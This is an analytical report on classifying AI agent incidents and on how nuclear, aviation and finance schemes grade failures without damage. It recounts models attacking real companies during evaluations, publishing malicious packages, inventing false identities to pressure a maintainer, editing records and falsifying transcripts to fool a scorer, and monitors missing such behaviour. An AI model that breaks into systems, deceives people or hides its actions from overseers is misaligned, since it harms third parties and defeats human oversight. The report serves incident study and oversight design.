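OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew about this until the review in late July.

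Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after it concluded that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. The registry's defences removed the package after about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

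Anthropic later corrected this account. It found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which makes the damage sound worse than it did in July.

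Anthropic originally said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It still found no sign that any of the models had concealed evidence or tried to evade oversight.

### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

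AISI lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. An analysis from 6 August lists 17, including 15 by Mythos 5. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so neither total is the number of separate incidents.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

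The agent deceived outsiders, but AISI doesn't report any attempt to deceive the testers. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. The agent's social engineering broke a limit that the testers had assumed but not stated.

It is unclear whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the evaluation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

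### An attack on a maintainer, and the hidden edits

In February 2026, during ordinary use rather than a test, a coding agent publicly attacked a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib who had rejected the agent's work. Any harm was to the maintainer's reputation or peace of mind, and nobody has reported that the agent deceived an overseer. Once the attack was public, stopping the agent could only have prevented further posts.

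The maintainer wasn't supervising the agent but could reject its code, and the code stayed rejected. Attacks like this would weaken a useful check, without any deception, if they made maintainers reluctant to reject agents' work.

Unlike this case, the hidden edits were concealed, affected only Anthropic's oversight, and did no reported damage before the company discovered them. It is not established whether the model thought it was in a test.

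### The classifications side by side

Entries in bold are published classifications. The others come from applying each scheme's rules to the facts above, so the people who run the schemes might decide differently. The MIT column gives each incident's highest grade, from 1 to 5, for any type of harm. Warning levels normally describe accumulated evidence, so an unpublished entry in the warning level column is the level the incident would support by itself.

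| Incident | AIID | OECD label | MIT severity | SB 53 | EU AI Act | METR axes | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face | **Incident 1604** | Incident | 2 or 3 | Probably reportable | Arguably reportable as a cybersecurity breach | Overreach: middle tiers. Deception: middle tiers | **Level 2** |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations | Incident | Incident | 2 or 3 | Probably not reportable | Arguably reportable as a cybersecurity breach or a breach of data rights | Overreach: middle tiers, if the model knew. Deception: lowest tier | **Level 2** |
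| False identities in AISI's test | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | 1 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Overreach: middle tiers. Deception: middle tiers | **Level 2** |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | **Incident 1373** | Incident, if the maintainer suffered harm | 1 or 2 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Overreach: lower tiers, if the user hadn't asked for it. Deception: lowest tier | **"Alert"** under Gomez and colleagues' procedure; probably Level 2 |
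| Hidden edits at Anthropic | Issue, or not admitted | Hazard | 1 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Overreach: middle tiers. Deception: middle tiers | Level 1 |

The Hugging Face intrusion is certainly in the AIID, because Atherton's roundup includes it. The roundup, which ends at Incident 1618, doesn't include Anthropic's break-ins or the AISI incident, but both seem to meet the AIID's definition. They happened in tests but also affected people outside them, as did the sandbox escape that the AIID admitted as Incident 1613.

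The MIT grades for the two sets of break-ins are rough because they depend partly on what the clean-up cost. The METR entries are also estimates because METR's catalogue predates the July events. The falsified command output in the Hugging Face case came closer to erasing evidence than anything in the catalogue, although the steps agents took to set it up were still visible.

The EU entries for the break-ins are the least certain, because the Code of Practice and the AI Act conflict over cybersecurity breaches. In the Hugging Face case, a lawyer could also dispute whether the duty covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. Opus 4.7's bulk download might count as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, regardless of how the rules treat cybersecurity breaches, if the data included personal information that EU law protects.

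### How three incidents reached Level 2

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applied its warning scheme to the first three incidents. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigns all three to Level 2, because they had moved from test environments to live systems and showed the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. IST also found goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case, and deception and manipulation in the AISI case, which it considers the most concerning of the three. In each incident, some safety classifiers were disabled, real-time monitoring was lacking and there was a route to the internet.

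IST describes the conduct as having appeared "in deployment, not just in testing". This is debatable, since every agent involved was taking part in an evaluation and only the targets were real. AISI describes its own case as an incident in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use. The Level 2 rating would stand even if all three incidents counted as tests, because under IST's rules several research findings that point to one indicator are enough.

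IST stopped at Level 2, and its analysis doesn't explain why the incidents fall short of the higher levels. If breaking into live systems counts as deployment, several incidents had occurred in real use, involving two developers' models, and at least one system had shown more than one indicator. Those are conditions for Level 3. The AISI case alone combined three indicators and included concealment, which are conditions for Level 4. IST may require all of a level's conditions to hold.

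The rating was also based on early evidence. METR didn't report the falsified transcripts until 26 August, so IST's analysis of the Hugging Face case doesn't list deception. Its analysis of the Anthropic case repeats an explanation that Anthropic later withdrew, that Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. These developments might not change the level, but they do change what a reader should learn from the incidents. IST calls for clearer disclosure standards, and a published rating would be more useful if it included the date of the evidence and a plan to revisit the rating.

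### Where the schemes disagree most

The AISI incident would receive the lowest grade on MIT's damage scale because the maintainer refused the malicious code, although IST finds it more worrying than the two sets of successful break-ins. If the maintainer had approved the code and people had installed it, the same conduct by the agent could have received a grade of 3 or 4, depending on the losses, and the OECD label would have changed from hazard to incident. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

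The AIID's near-harm rule works better here. The maintainer, an outside person, interrupted a chain of events that could readily have done harm, which is almost exactly what the rule describes. Because the agent's target was outside AISI's system, the maintainer was clearly not a built-in safeguard.

SB 53 also separates the AISI incident from the Hugging Face intrusion, but on the basis of who was deceived. Its fourth kind of incident covers deception against the developer. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified transcripts to fool OpenAI's scorer, although the check they were trying to pass didn't exist. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The agents also escaped OpenAI's controls and attacked another company, which makes it easier to argue that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the AISI case, the agent used false identities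 to deceive a maintainer who had no connection with its developer. California would therefore probably require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion but not on the AISI incident.

The rule is still defensible, because the law is meant to alert the state when developers are losing control of their models, and a developer that can't trust its transcripts has a serious problem. But when a model invents people and pressures a stranger, that is also evidence of how it might treat its overseers. The Anthropic break-ins fall outside the rule more clearly, because Anthropic found no deception of this kind.

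A proposed federal law would go further in excluding tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the intrusion as an example of the problem. It says the bill would require reports of a short list of events, including a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, but the event would have to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion happened during a structured test, so the bill wouldn't have required anyone to report it.

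That exclusion would also cover Anthropic's break-ins and the AISI incident, and probably the hidden edits, which happened in internal testing. SB 53's narrower exclusion suits these cases better because it doesn't exempt tests that go wrong in ways the developer didn't plan.

The schemes agree less about the matplotlib attack than its low harm grade suggests. It got the highest score of any incident in the Loss of Control Observatory's original study, partly because a public attack leaves excellent evidence. Under Gomez and colleagues' procedure, it got only an "alert", the middle outcome. The result would have been "escalate" if they had judged that the developer had lost control of the agent.

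### Crossing a boundary without deceiving anyone

The break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models are the best test of whether a scheme can separate an agent that goes too far from one that deceives its overseers. They did similar damage to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since both involved breaking into live systems and taking data. But OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls to reach the internet, while Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. Claude also didn't falsify its transcripts, so Anthropic could read what each model had done, though nobody looked for months.

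It is unclear which boundary Claude crossed. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope, so it broke no explicit instruction by going online. The clearer boundary was other people's property, which the models should have respected without being told to. Opus 4.7 violated it most plainly, because it accepted that its target was real and assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

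Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, which could have been an honest mistake, a convenient one or a false statement. Anthropic tested these explanations in several ways:

- It edited the transcript to make the environment look more real, then ran the model again from that point. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous.
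- It showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the earlier context. They were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real.
- It asked the model about possible harm under different conditions. The model was more willing to admit the possibility when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
- It examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

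The first two results suggest biased reasoning more than deception. Someone who wants to finish a task can talk themselves into believing it is harmless without intending to mislead anyone else. The third is more worrying because it suggests that what the model admits depends partly on who is watching. But those answers came from questions Anthropic asked after the incident, so they aren't evidence that the model was hiding something at the time.

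Biased reasoning can still weaken oversight. Anthropic ran several of its newer monitors on the transcripts to see which would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. If that monitor had been the only check, Anthropic would have missed a real attack, whether or not the model meant to mislead the monitor. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

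The change in Anthropic's account affects some schemes much more than others. Under the July account, METR would probably have treated the Mythos 5 case as a mistake and left it out of its catalogue. Under the later account, METR could reasonably include it, with a higher score for overreach and the lowest score for deception. The MIT grade would not change, because the 15 systems ran the same package under either account.

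A classifier who relied on a model's stated belief could therefore excuse behaviour that needed attention. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure even when the model's reasoning says that it is in a simulation. They found similar problems in models from several developers, so the issue isn't limited to Mythos 5.

This argument has a limit. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation to test two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions substantially less often, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to the real world. An attack on a company that a model has correctly identified as fake doesn't show that the model would attack a real one. The best evidence comes from cases like Opus 4.7's, where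 the model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway.

The break-ins should be recorded as crossed boundaries with no established deception of overseers, with a note that Mythos 5's reasoning later misled a monitor. Calling the whole incident deceptive would group it with the hidden edits, even though Anthropic found the models' actions laid out in their transcripts. Calling it an operational failure, as Anthropic first did, would leave out what the models chose to do with an open connection.

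### Why most schemes miss the hidden edits

The hidden edits count for little or nothing under every scheme except METR's. Each of the other schemes requires something different, such as actual harm, a forecast of harm or signs from real use.

Correcting one rule would change only one or two entries. If California dropped its requirement about catastrophic risk, the hidden edits would probably become reportable, but MIT would still grade them 1. If MIT added loss of control as a type of harm, its grade for them might rise to 2, but Anthropic would have no new duty to report.

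METR's scheme covers the case because neither of its scores requires an injured party. The case is also the clearest example among the five of a system that broke a limit and then hid the breach from the people responsible for the system. The agents in the Hugging Face case did more to falsify their records, but METR found that they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. In the AISI case, the agent hid its purpose from a stranger.

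A government deciding where to send investigators in July 2026 would have been right to put the attack on Hugging Face ahead of a gap in one project's change history. But this ranking puts the gap last, even though it is the incident that bears most directly on whether developers can trust their models' records.

The hidden edits are also the incident that could most easily have gone unreported. If Anthropic had left them out of its system card, there would have been nothing to classify under any of these schemes. The other four could have come to light in other ways. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The AISI agent approached members of the public, and the matplotlib attack was public from the start. Anthropic found its models' break-ins itself, and the two affected organisations it could initially reach hadn't noticed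 them, but their systems might still have held evidence.

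## How nuclear power, aviation and public health grade failures without damage

Most schemes for AI incidents give the hidden edits little weight because the edits did no reported damage. Other industries faced this problem long before AI agents. A nuclear plant can lose its emergency power for a month without releasing any radiation, and two aircraft can pass within 100 feet of each other without colliding. Nuclear and aviation authorities grade such events by which safeguards remained or how narrow the margin was. The criteria in public health rules include the type of event, and those in EU financial rules include whether small incidents keep recurring.

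### Safeguards left at a nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together in 1990 to develop the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), for telling the public how serious an event is. The scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Events with no safety significance are Level 0. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster is Level 7, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is Level 5, and an event that causes a single death from radiation is Level 4.

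The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) has raters assess an event's effects on people and the environment, on a facility's radiation barriers, and on "defence in depth", then use the highest of the three ratings. Defence in depth means overlapping layers of protection, which an advisory group to the IAEA describes as compensating for a failure before it harms anyone. The scale has always included this criterion because most events involve failed equipment or procedures but have no actual consequences. Raters who looked only at consequences would put all of these events at Level 0.

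For shut-down reactors, research reactors and fuel plants, raters first work out how bad an accident could be if every safeguard failed. They then count the independent safeguards that were left:

| Safeguards left | Worst possible accident is Level 5, 6 or 7 | Worst possible accident is Level 3 or 4 | Worst possible accident is Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
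| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), an event without actual consequences can be rated no higher than Level 3, and it can reach Level 3 only if the worst possible accident would be rated Level 5 or above.

To count as a safeguard for the IAEA, a measure should fail no more than about once in every 100 times it is needed. Two alarms that rely on the same switch count as one safeguard. Surveillance counts only if someone also has the means to correct the problems it detects.

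Time can count as a safeguard if staff have long enough to try several remedies. In two of the manual's examples, a false pressure signal closes the valves of a shut-down reactor's cooling system, and staff reopen them before the water gets too hot. In one, the reactor has been off for a week and staff have at least ten hours to act, so the manual rates the event Level 0. In the other, the reactor has only just shut down and staff have about an hour, so the manual rates it Level 3.

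Raters use a different method for a reactor that is running. They consider whether an event required the safety systems to work, how often the plant's designers expected such an event, and how well the systems could respond. Suppose a plant has four diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid. If the grid fails and all four start, the event is rated Level 0. If all four have been out of order for a month and the plant had no other protection, the event is probably rated Level 3 even if the grid never failed, because grid failures are common enough that the plant avoided one only by luck.

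### How a Swedish power failure reached Level 2

In one of the manual's worked examples, two emergency generators failed to supply power. The IAEA doesn't name the plant in the example, but the details match the 2006 event at Forsmark in Sweden, which the manual lists elsewhere at Level 2.

Errors during a test caused an electrical fault that cut the reactor off from the grid. The voltage inside the plant rose to about 120% of normal and knocked out two of its four uninterruptible power supplies. Without them, two of the four diesel generators couldn't connect. The reactor shut down safely, but control room staff lost many of their instrument readings and had difficulty supervising the plant. They restored power to the affected systems by hand after about 20 minutes.

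The rating went as follows:

1. There were no actual consequences, so only defence in depth mattered.
2. The reactor had shut down and partly lost grid power, both of which engineers expect during a plant's life.
3. Two of the four backup systems were unavailable, which the plant's operating rules allowed for a limited time. The scale gives Level 1 or 2 for this combination.
4. The IAEA chose Level 1, because all the cooling systems were available once staff switched the power over.
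5. It then added a level, because the same voltage surge could easily have disabled all four power supplies.

The IAEA also rated a scenario in which the plant lost the grid completely during a similar surge. Staff would have had about 40 minutes to connect the generators by hand. The rating for this scenario was only Level 1, so the final rating came from the first analysis.

Raters can add a level for a common cause failure (when one cause disables several safeguards, as at Forsmark), inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture. They can also do so if missing or misleading information makes systems difficult to operate, or if deliberate action by staff takes a plant outside its operating limits. All these factors together can add only one level.

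The IAEA advises against using the scale to compare the safety of different plants or countries, since they may report minor events differently and serious events are too few for meaningful comparison. A record of AI incidents would have the same problem even if every incident were graded correctly.

### Margin in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets rules for investigating accidents in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The annex defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, from the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, notes that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. Annex 13 calls for countries to investigate serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kg, so that they can learn from these incidents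 before anyone is hurt.

ICAO's guidance includes 20 examples of likely serious incidents. Some countries used them as a checklist, which ICAO hadn't intended, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022). In 2020 ICAO added a two-part test. Investigators decide whether the event could credibly have become an accident, then whether the remaining defences were effective or limited, considering only defences that worked or were still in place. An event is a serious incident if an accident was credible and the defences were limited. Under ICAO's *Identification of serious incidents*, even an event on the list of examples may not qualify if effective defences remained.

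When two aircraft on a collision course get too close, the event is an ordinary incident if both have collision-avoidance systems and the pilots follow the systems' instructions, because the defences were probably effective. It is a serious incident if the aircraft pass within 100 feet before air traffic control notices.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau stresses that investigators should use the most credible scenario, because otherwise every incident would look like a potential catastrophe. This makes the aviation test narrower than the OECD's definition of an AI hazard, which requires plausible harm regardless of what prevented it. The aviation test still leaves room for judgement, and the Bureau reports a suggestion that countries investigate too few serious incidents.

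Near collisions also have a separate grading system based on the margin that remained. The UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings* assesses what actually took place, not what might have happened, and uses these categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | There was a serious risk of collision |
| B | The safety of the aircraft may have been compromised |
| C | There was no risk of collision |
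| D | There is too little information to decide |
| E | Normal safety standards applied |

The UK Airprox Board (2019) grades near collisions between aircraft without considering how much harm a collision would have caused. A near collision between two small private planes can therefore get the same grade as one between two full airliners. The Board bases the grade on a review of how well each safety barrier worked, such as air traffic control or the pilots' awareness. An event belongs in Category A if only luck prevented a collision, for example because neither pilot saw the other aircraft in time.

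Category D would be useful for AI incidents, especially when a system may have altered the evidence. On MIT's severity scale, an event with missing logs can look much like one that investigators have examined and found harmless. A separate category would show that investigators had not yet determined whether the event was harmless.

### Diseases that countries report from one case

The International Health Regulations (World Health Organization, 2024, amended text) require countries to report certain public health events. For a few diseases, they must report even a single case. Gomez and colleagues, who modeled their AI escalation procedure on this rule, give smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza as examples.

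This rule depends on the type of event rather than the damage. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so even a patient who recovers is evidence that the virus has returned. If a country waited until deaths passed a threshold, the disease might spread too far to contain.

The closest AI equivalent of a disease that doctors must report urgently after a single case is probably a model copying its own weights to an outside server. This should be extremely rare, logs may be able to confirm it, and a delay could make it much harder to reverse. Deception is a worse fit because there is no equivalent of a laboratory test to confirm it. Attempts to get around restrictions are so common that an authority would learn little from an urgent report of each one.

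### Small incidents with a shared cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident is usually major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than two hours' downtime for a critical service, or costs above €100,000.

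Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet these criteria. Suppose a faulty update takes a bank's payment system down for 80 minutes in March and again in May, costing €60,000 each time. Each failure falls below the thresholds for downtime and cost, but together they exceed both. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month. The Commission included this rule because repeated minor incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. EU cybersecurity rules for some other companies have a similar test, as Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) shows.

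DORA adds up the consequences of repeated incidents. This approach would help with AI agents that repeatedly cause small losses in the same way, but it would do much less for harmless deception. If an agent hides ten edits that cause no losses or downtime, the totals are still zero. A rule for interference with oversight would have to count the acts themselves.

Gomez and colleagues describe another financial practice that comes closer to this, in which firms compare their fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could similarly investigate if attempts to bypass restrictions rose from one in 10,000 responses to three in 10,000, even if every attempt failed. Gomez and colleagues point out that this approach works only once firms categorise events in the same way. The developer would also need to keep its monitoring constant, because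 a better monitor could detect more attempts even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

### Applying these measures to AI incidents

The aviation test suits the UK AI Security Institute's incident better than a damage scale does. An accident was credible because the maintainer who refused the agent's malicious code could have approved it, and other people could then have installed it. The narrow margin the Institute reported suggests that the remaining defences were limited, so the event would count as a serious incident.

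The IAEA similarly grades large releases of radioactive material by the amount released instead of the doses people received, because a good evacuation can keep doses low after a severe accident. Likewise, the agent's conduct shouldn't get a low grade just because the maintainer was alert.

These methods give less weight to the hidden edits. The most credible result was a software bug or nothing at all, so an aviation investigator would probably call them an ordinary incident. The nuclear scale would limit a single software project to a low grade, because even the worst outcome would be limited. The misleading change history might justify the extra level and raise the grade from 0 to 1. That gives the edits some weight, but both methods measure how close an event came to an accident, and people can lose control of a system without coming close to one. An AI version could count safeguards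 against a different outcome, such as a model operating beyond its developer's control.

Forecasting is also easier for nuclear raters because each reactor has a safety analysis that lists the events it might face and how often to expect them, and the amount of radioactive material on site limits how bad an accident can be. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limit, since the same model could be editing a spreadsheet at one company and managing a chemical plant at another. A rater would have to determine the worst possible outcome for each use.

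The IAEA's rules on what counts as a safeguard transfer well to AI. Under those rules, a radiation alarm counts only if staff can and will respond appropriately and quickly enough. By that standard, the monitoring tool that alerted OpenAI's staff before the Hugging Face break-in was not a working safeguard, because the staff let the run continue.

Developers can also find out which safeguards would have worked by running them on old transcripts, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins. A count based on such tests would be more reliable than a list of the monitors a company had installed.

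### Safeguards against a system that adapts

Counting safeguards works best when they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and do so independently, all three should fail together about once in a million times. But if one method defeats all three once in 1,000 times, they fail together about 1,000 times as often.

The Forsmark incident was rated one level higher because a single voltage surge disabled several safety systems. The surge did this by accident, whereas an AI agent may look for a method that gets past every safeguard. Three monitors built on the same language model might all accept the same misleading explanation, so a record that counts them as three separate safeguards could overstate the protection they provide.

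The nuclear scale gives only Level 1 when a safeguard was out of order but the event it guards against was unlikely and didn't happen. It does so because the two failures are usually independent. For example, the chance of losing the grid is usually about the same whether or not the backup diesel generators work, so raters can estimate the chance of each failure separately. An AI agent, however, might disable a monitor because it is about to do something forbidden. An event that is unlikely while the monitor works may become likely once the monitor is off, so Level 1 would be too low.

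Concealment can also make failures harder to grade. In another of the IAEA's examples, staff left four valves closed after a test, and a reactor ran for 18 days without its containment spray before a monthly check found the problem. An AI agent that disabled a safeguard could restore the setting before the next check or remove the change from the log, and the inspector would then count the safeguard as working when it hadn't been.

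The nuclear scale gives concealment little weight. If an agent defeated several safeguards with one method, misled staff about it and deliberately broke an operating limit, raters would have three reasons to raise the rating but could raise it by only one level. This cap is reasonable for machinery, where misleading readings usually make a failure worse instead of being part of a plan. For AI incidents, concealment needs its own entry because it affects how far anyone can trust the rest of the record.

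### Whether human sabotage poses the same problem

People can adapt and hide things too. An employee at a nuclear plant could disable several safety systems and falsify the maintenance records, and a hacker could break into a bank and erase the logs. If safety authorities already deal with intelligent opponents, AI systems may not need a new approach.

Classifying interference with oversight is an old problem, but the nuclear event scale, INES, doesn't solve it. INES covers only safety, and the IAEA says it is not intended for "security-related events" or for malicious acts that deliberately expose people to radiation. The scale therefore largely excludes the kind of sabotage that most resembles interference by an AI system.

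There are partial exceptions. The scale covers lost and stolen radioactive material, and it lists the theft of a moisture-density gauge as an example of a Level 1 event. It also covers staff who break the rules. In one case, a diesel generator was out of service for about six hours, and workers didn't test the other backup systems as the rules required. Those systems were working, so the basic grade was Level 0, but the IAEA raised it to Level 1 because the workers had no justification for skipping the tests. However, skipping a test isn't an attempt to defeat the plant's defences.

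Security rules are a better model for deliberate interference. Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the systems behind a bank's critical services counts as a major incident if it may lead to data losses, even if nobody yet knows of any damage. The European Commission wanted to include intrusions because their effects may take time to appear.

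The word "malicious" would make this rule too narrow if regulators copied it for AI. An agent that breaks into a bank's records to finish a job faster may not be malicious in any ordinary sense, but the bank's controls have still failed. The rule could require only that access be unauthorised, which investigators can often establish from permissions and logs. The current wording also requires access to be successful, which excludes failed attempts, although DORA lets firms report significant cyber threats voluntarily.

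A count of remaining safeguards is worth recording because it doesn't depend on motive. If two of three monitors stop working, one is left whether the cause was a power surge, a saboteur or an AI agent. But if an agent disabled those two, the third is much less reassuring until someone has tested it against the same agent.

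## What a record must distinguish to track loss of controllability

AI incident records usually lack several facts about control, including how many safeguards still work. The proposal below is this reference's own and would give every incident two separate grades, one for the harm it did and one for how much control people lost. Reviewers would record the facts behind the control grade in separate fields. Most parts of the proposal come from existing schemes, but nobody has tested the combination. The harm grade could come from MIT's severity scale or something similar, so the control grade and its fields need most of the work.

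### Why one combined score fails

Risk analysts often rank dangers by multiplying an event's likelihood by the damage it would do. Suppose an AI agent at a power company switches off its monitoring program for an hour and does nothing else. The damage is $0, so the event scores zero whatever its likelihood, the same as an hour in which nothing happened.

An analyst could use potential damage instead. Suppose an unmonitored agent at this company could have caused a blackout costing $10 billion. The score then depends on the chance that switching off the monitor would have led to a blackout:

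| Assumed chance of a blackout | Score (potential damage × chance) | Compared with a real data loss costing $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1,000 | Far lower |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | Lower |
| 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | 20 times higher |

The agent did the same thing in every row, but the highest score is 100,000 times the lowest. Engineers can narrow such a range for a pump or a valve because they know how often these fail. They have no comparable history for agents that switch off monitors, so two careful analysts could choose different rows. If one scored the 2027 incidents and the other scored the 2028 incidents, the scores would show a trend caused only by the analysts' different assumptions.

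Adding the two grades avoids the unknown probability, but the total can stay the same even when AI systems become much harder to control. Suppose every incident in a database has a harm grade of 4 and a control grade of 1 in one year, then a harm grade of 1 and a control grade of 4 two years later. Each incident's total is 5 in both years. Taking the higher grade, as the IAEA does with its three criteria, has the same problem because it gives 4 in both years.

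An official with one team of investigators still has to decide whether to investigate a damaging accident or a harmless deception first. The official can make that decision using two separate grades and whatever probability seems convincing at the time. If a database publishes only the combined score, nobody can remove the old probability estimate when better evidence arrives.

### The fields behind the control grade

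| Field | What reviewers record | Main sources of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Means of oversight | Whether the conduct affected people's ability to observe, limit, test, correct or stop the system, and whether those people were users, deployers or developers | Chin and colleagues; SB 53 |
| Outcome | Attempted, partly effective or effective | Bouke |
| What ended the event | The system itself, a planned safeguard, an outsider or chance | Atherton and McGregor; UK Airprox Board |
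| Safeguards left | How many independent, tested safeguards still worked | IAEA |
| Time and cost | How long people lacked control, and what they did to restore it | Gruetzemacher; Gomez and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
| Knowing conduct | Evidence that the system acted against a limit it had information about, with a level of confidence | METR; Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
| Setting | Real use, an ordinary test, or a test designed to elicit the conduct | METR; Institute for Security and Technology |
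| Access | What the system could reach, and what it had permission to use | Stix and colleagues |
| Shared cause | Links to earlier events with the same apparent cause | DORA; Gomez and colleagues |

A single event may need several entries in the first field. For example, the hidden edits affected both a file permission, which limits what the model can do, and a change history, which lets staff see what it has done. Sidhu and colleagues let reporters repeat part of their template for each AI system involved in an incident, and reviewers could similarly repeat the first field for each means of oversight affected.

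A record needs separate fields for an event's outcome and for what ended the event. Two events at OpenAI, described in its account of restoring staff access to models that can work on long tasks, show why. In the first, a model noticed that a computing resource was missing and, without a good reason, connected to other machines assigned to the employee it was working for. It then tried and failed to connect to machines belonging to other employees. In the second, a model whose commands kept hanging tried to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Access restrictions presumably ended the first event, which is some evidence that a safeguard worked. The second ended by chance, and an engineer who read only "no damage" might wrongly conclude that safeguards had stopped it.

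For this field, planned safeguards include any employee whose job is to check the system. Discovery by someone doing other work counts as chance. Under the AIID's near-harm rule, whether an event is admitted can depend on who noticed it. This record avoids that problem because who noticed the event affects only one field.

Reviewers should count a safeguard as working only if someone has tested it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Before that test, a list of installed monitors would have overstated Anthropic's protection. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that makes unauthorised changes detectable. If the agent could have rewritten a log undetected, reviewers shouldn't count that log until someone has compared it with another source.

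To show how long people lacked control of a system, a record needs at least three dates: when the conduct began, when people detected it, and when they could again observe, correct and stop the system. Sidhu and colleagues' template already includes start, detection and end dates, and the reporter marks each as known, estimated or unknown. They point out that "end date" in the European Commission's form could mean either when the system was repaired or when the harm ended. People can regain control before or after both.

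Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into containing the incident, restoring control, repairing the technical systems and repairing the effects on society. These can finish at different times. For example, Hugging Face cut off the last of OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI knew the agents were its own, and a single "resolved" date would not show that gap.

Gomez and colleagues left the delay before detection out of their escalation criteria because it reflects the monitoring system, not the incident. That makes sense when officials must decide whether an incident needs an international response. But a record that tracks loss of controllability must include the delay, because people can't correct conduct they haven't noticed, and a lengthening delay would be one of the clearest signs that oversight was getting worse.

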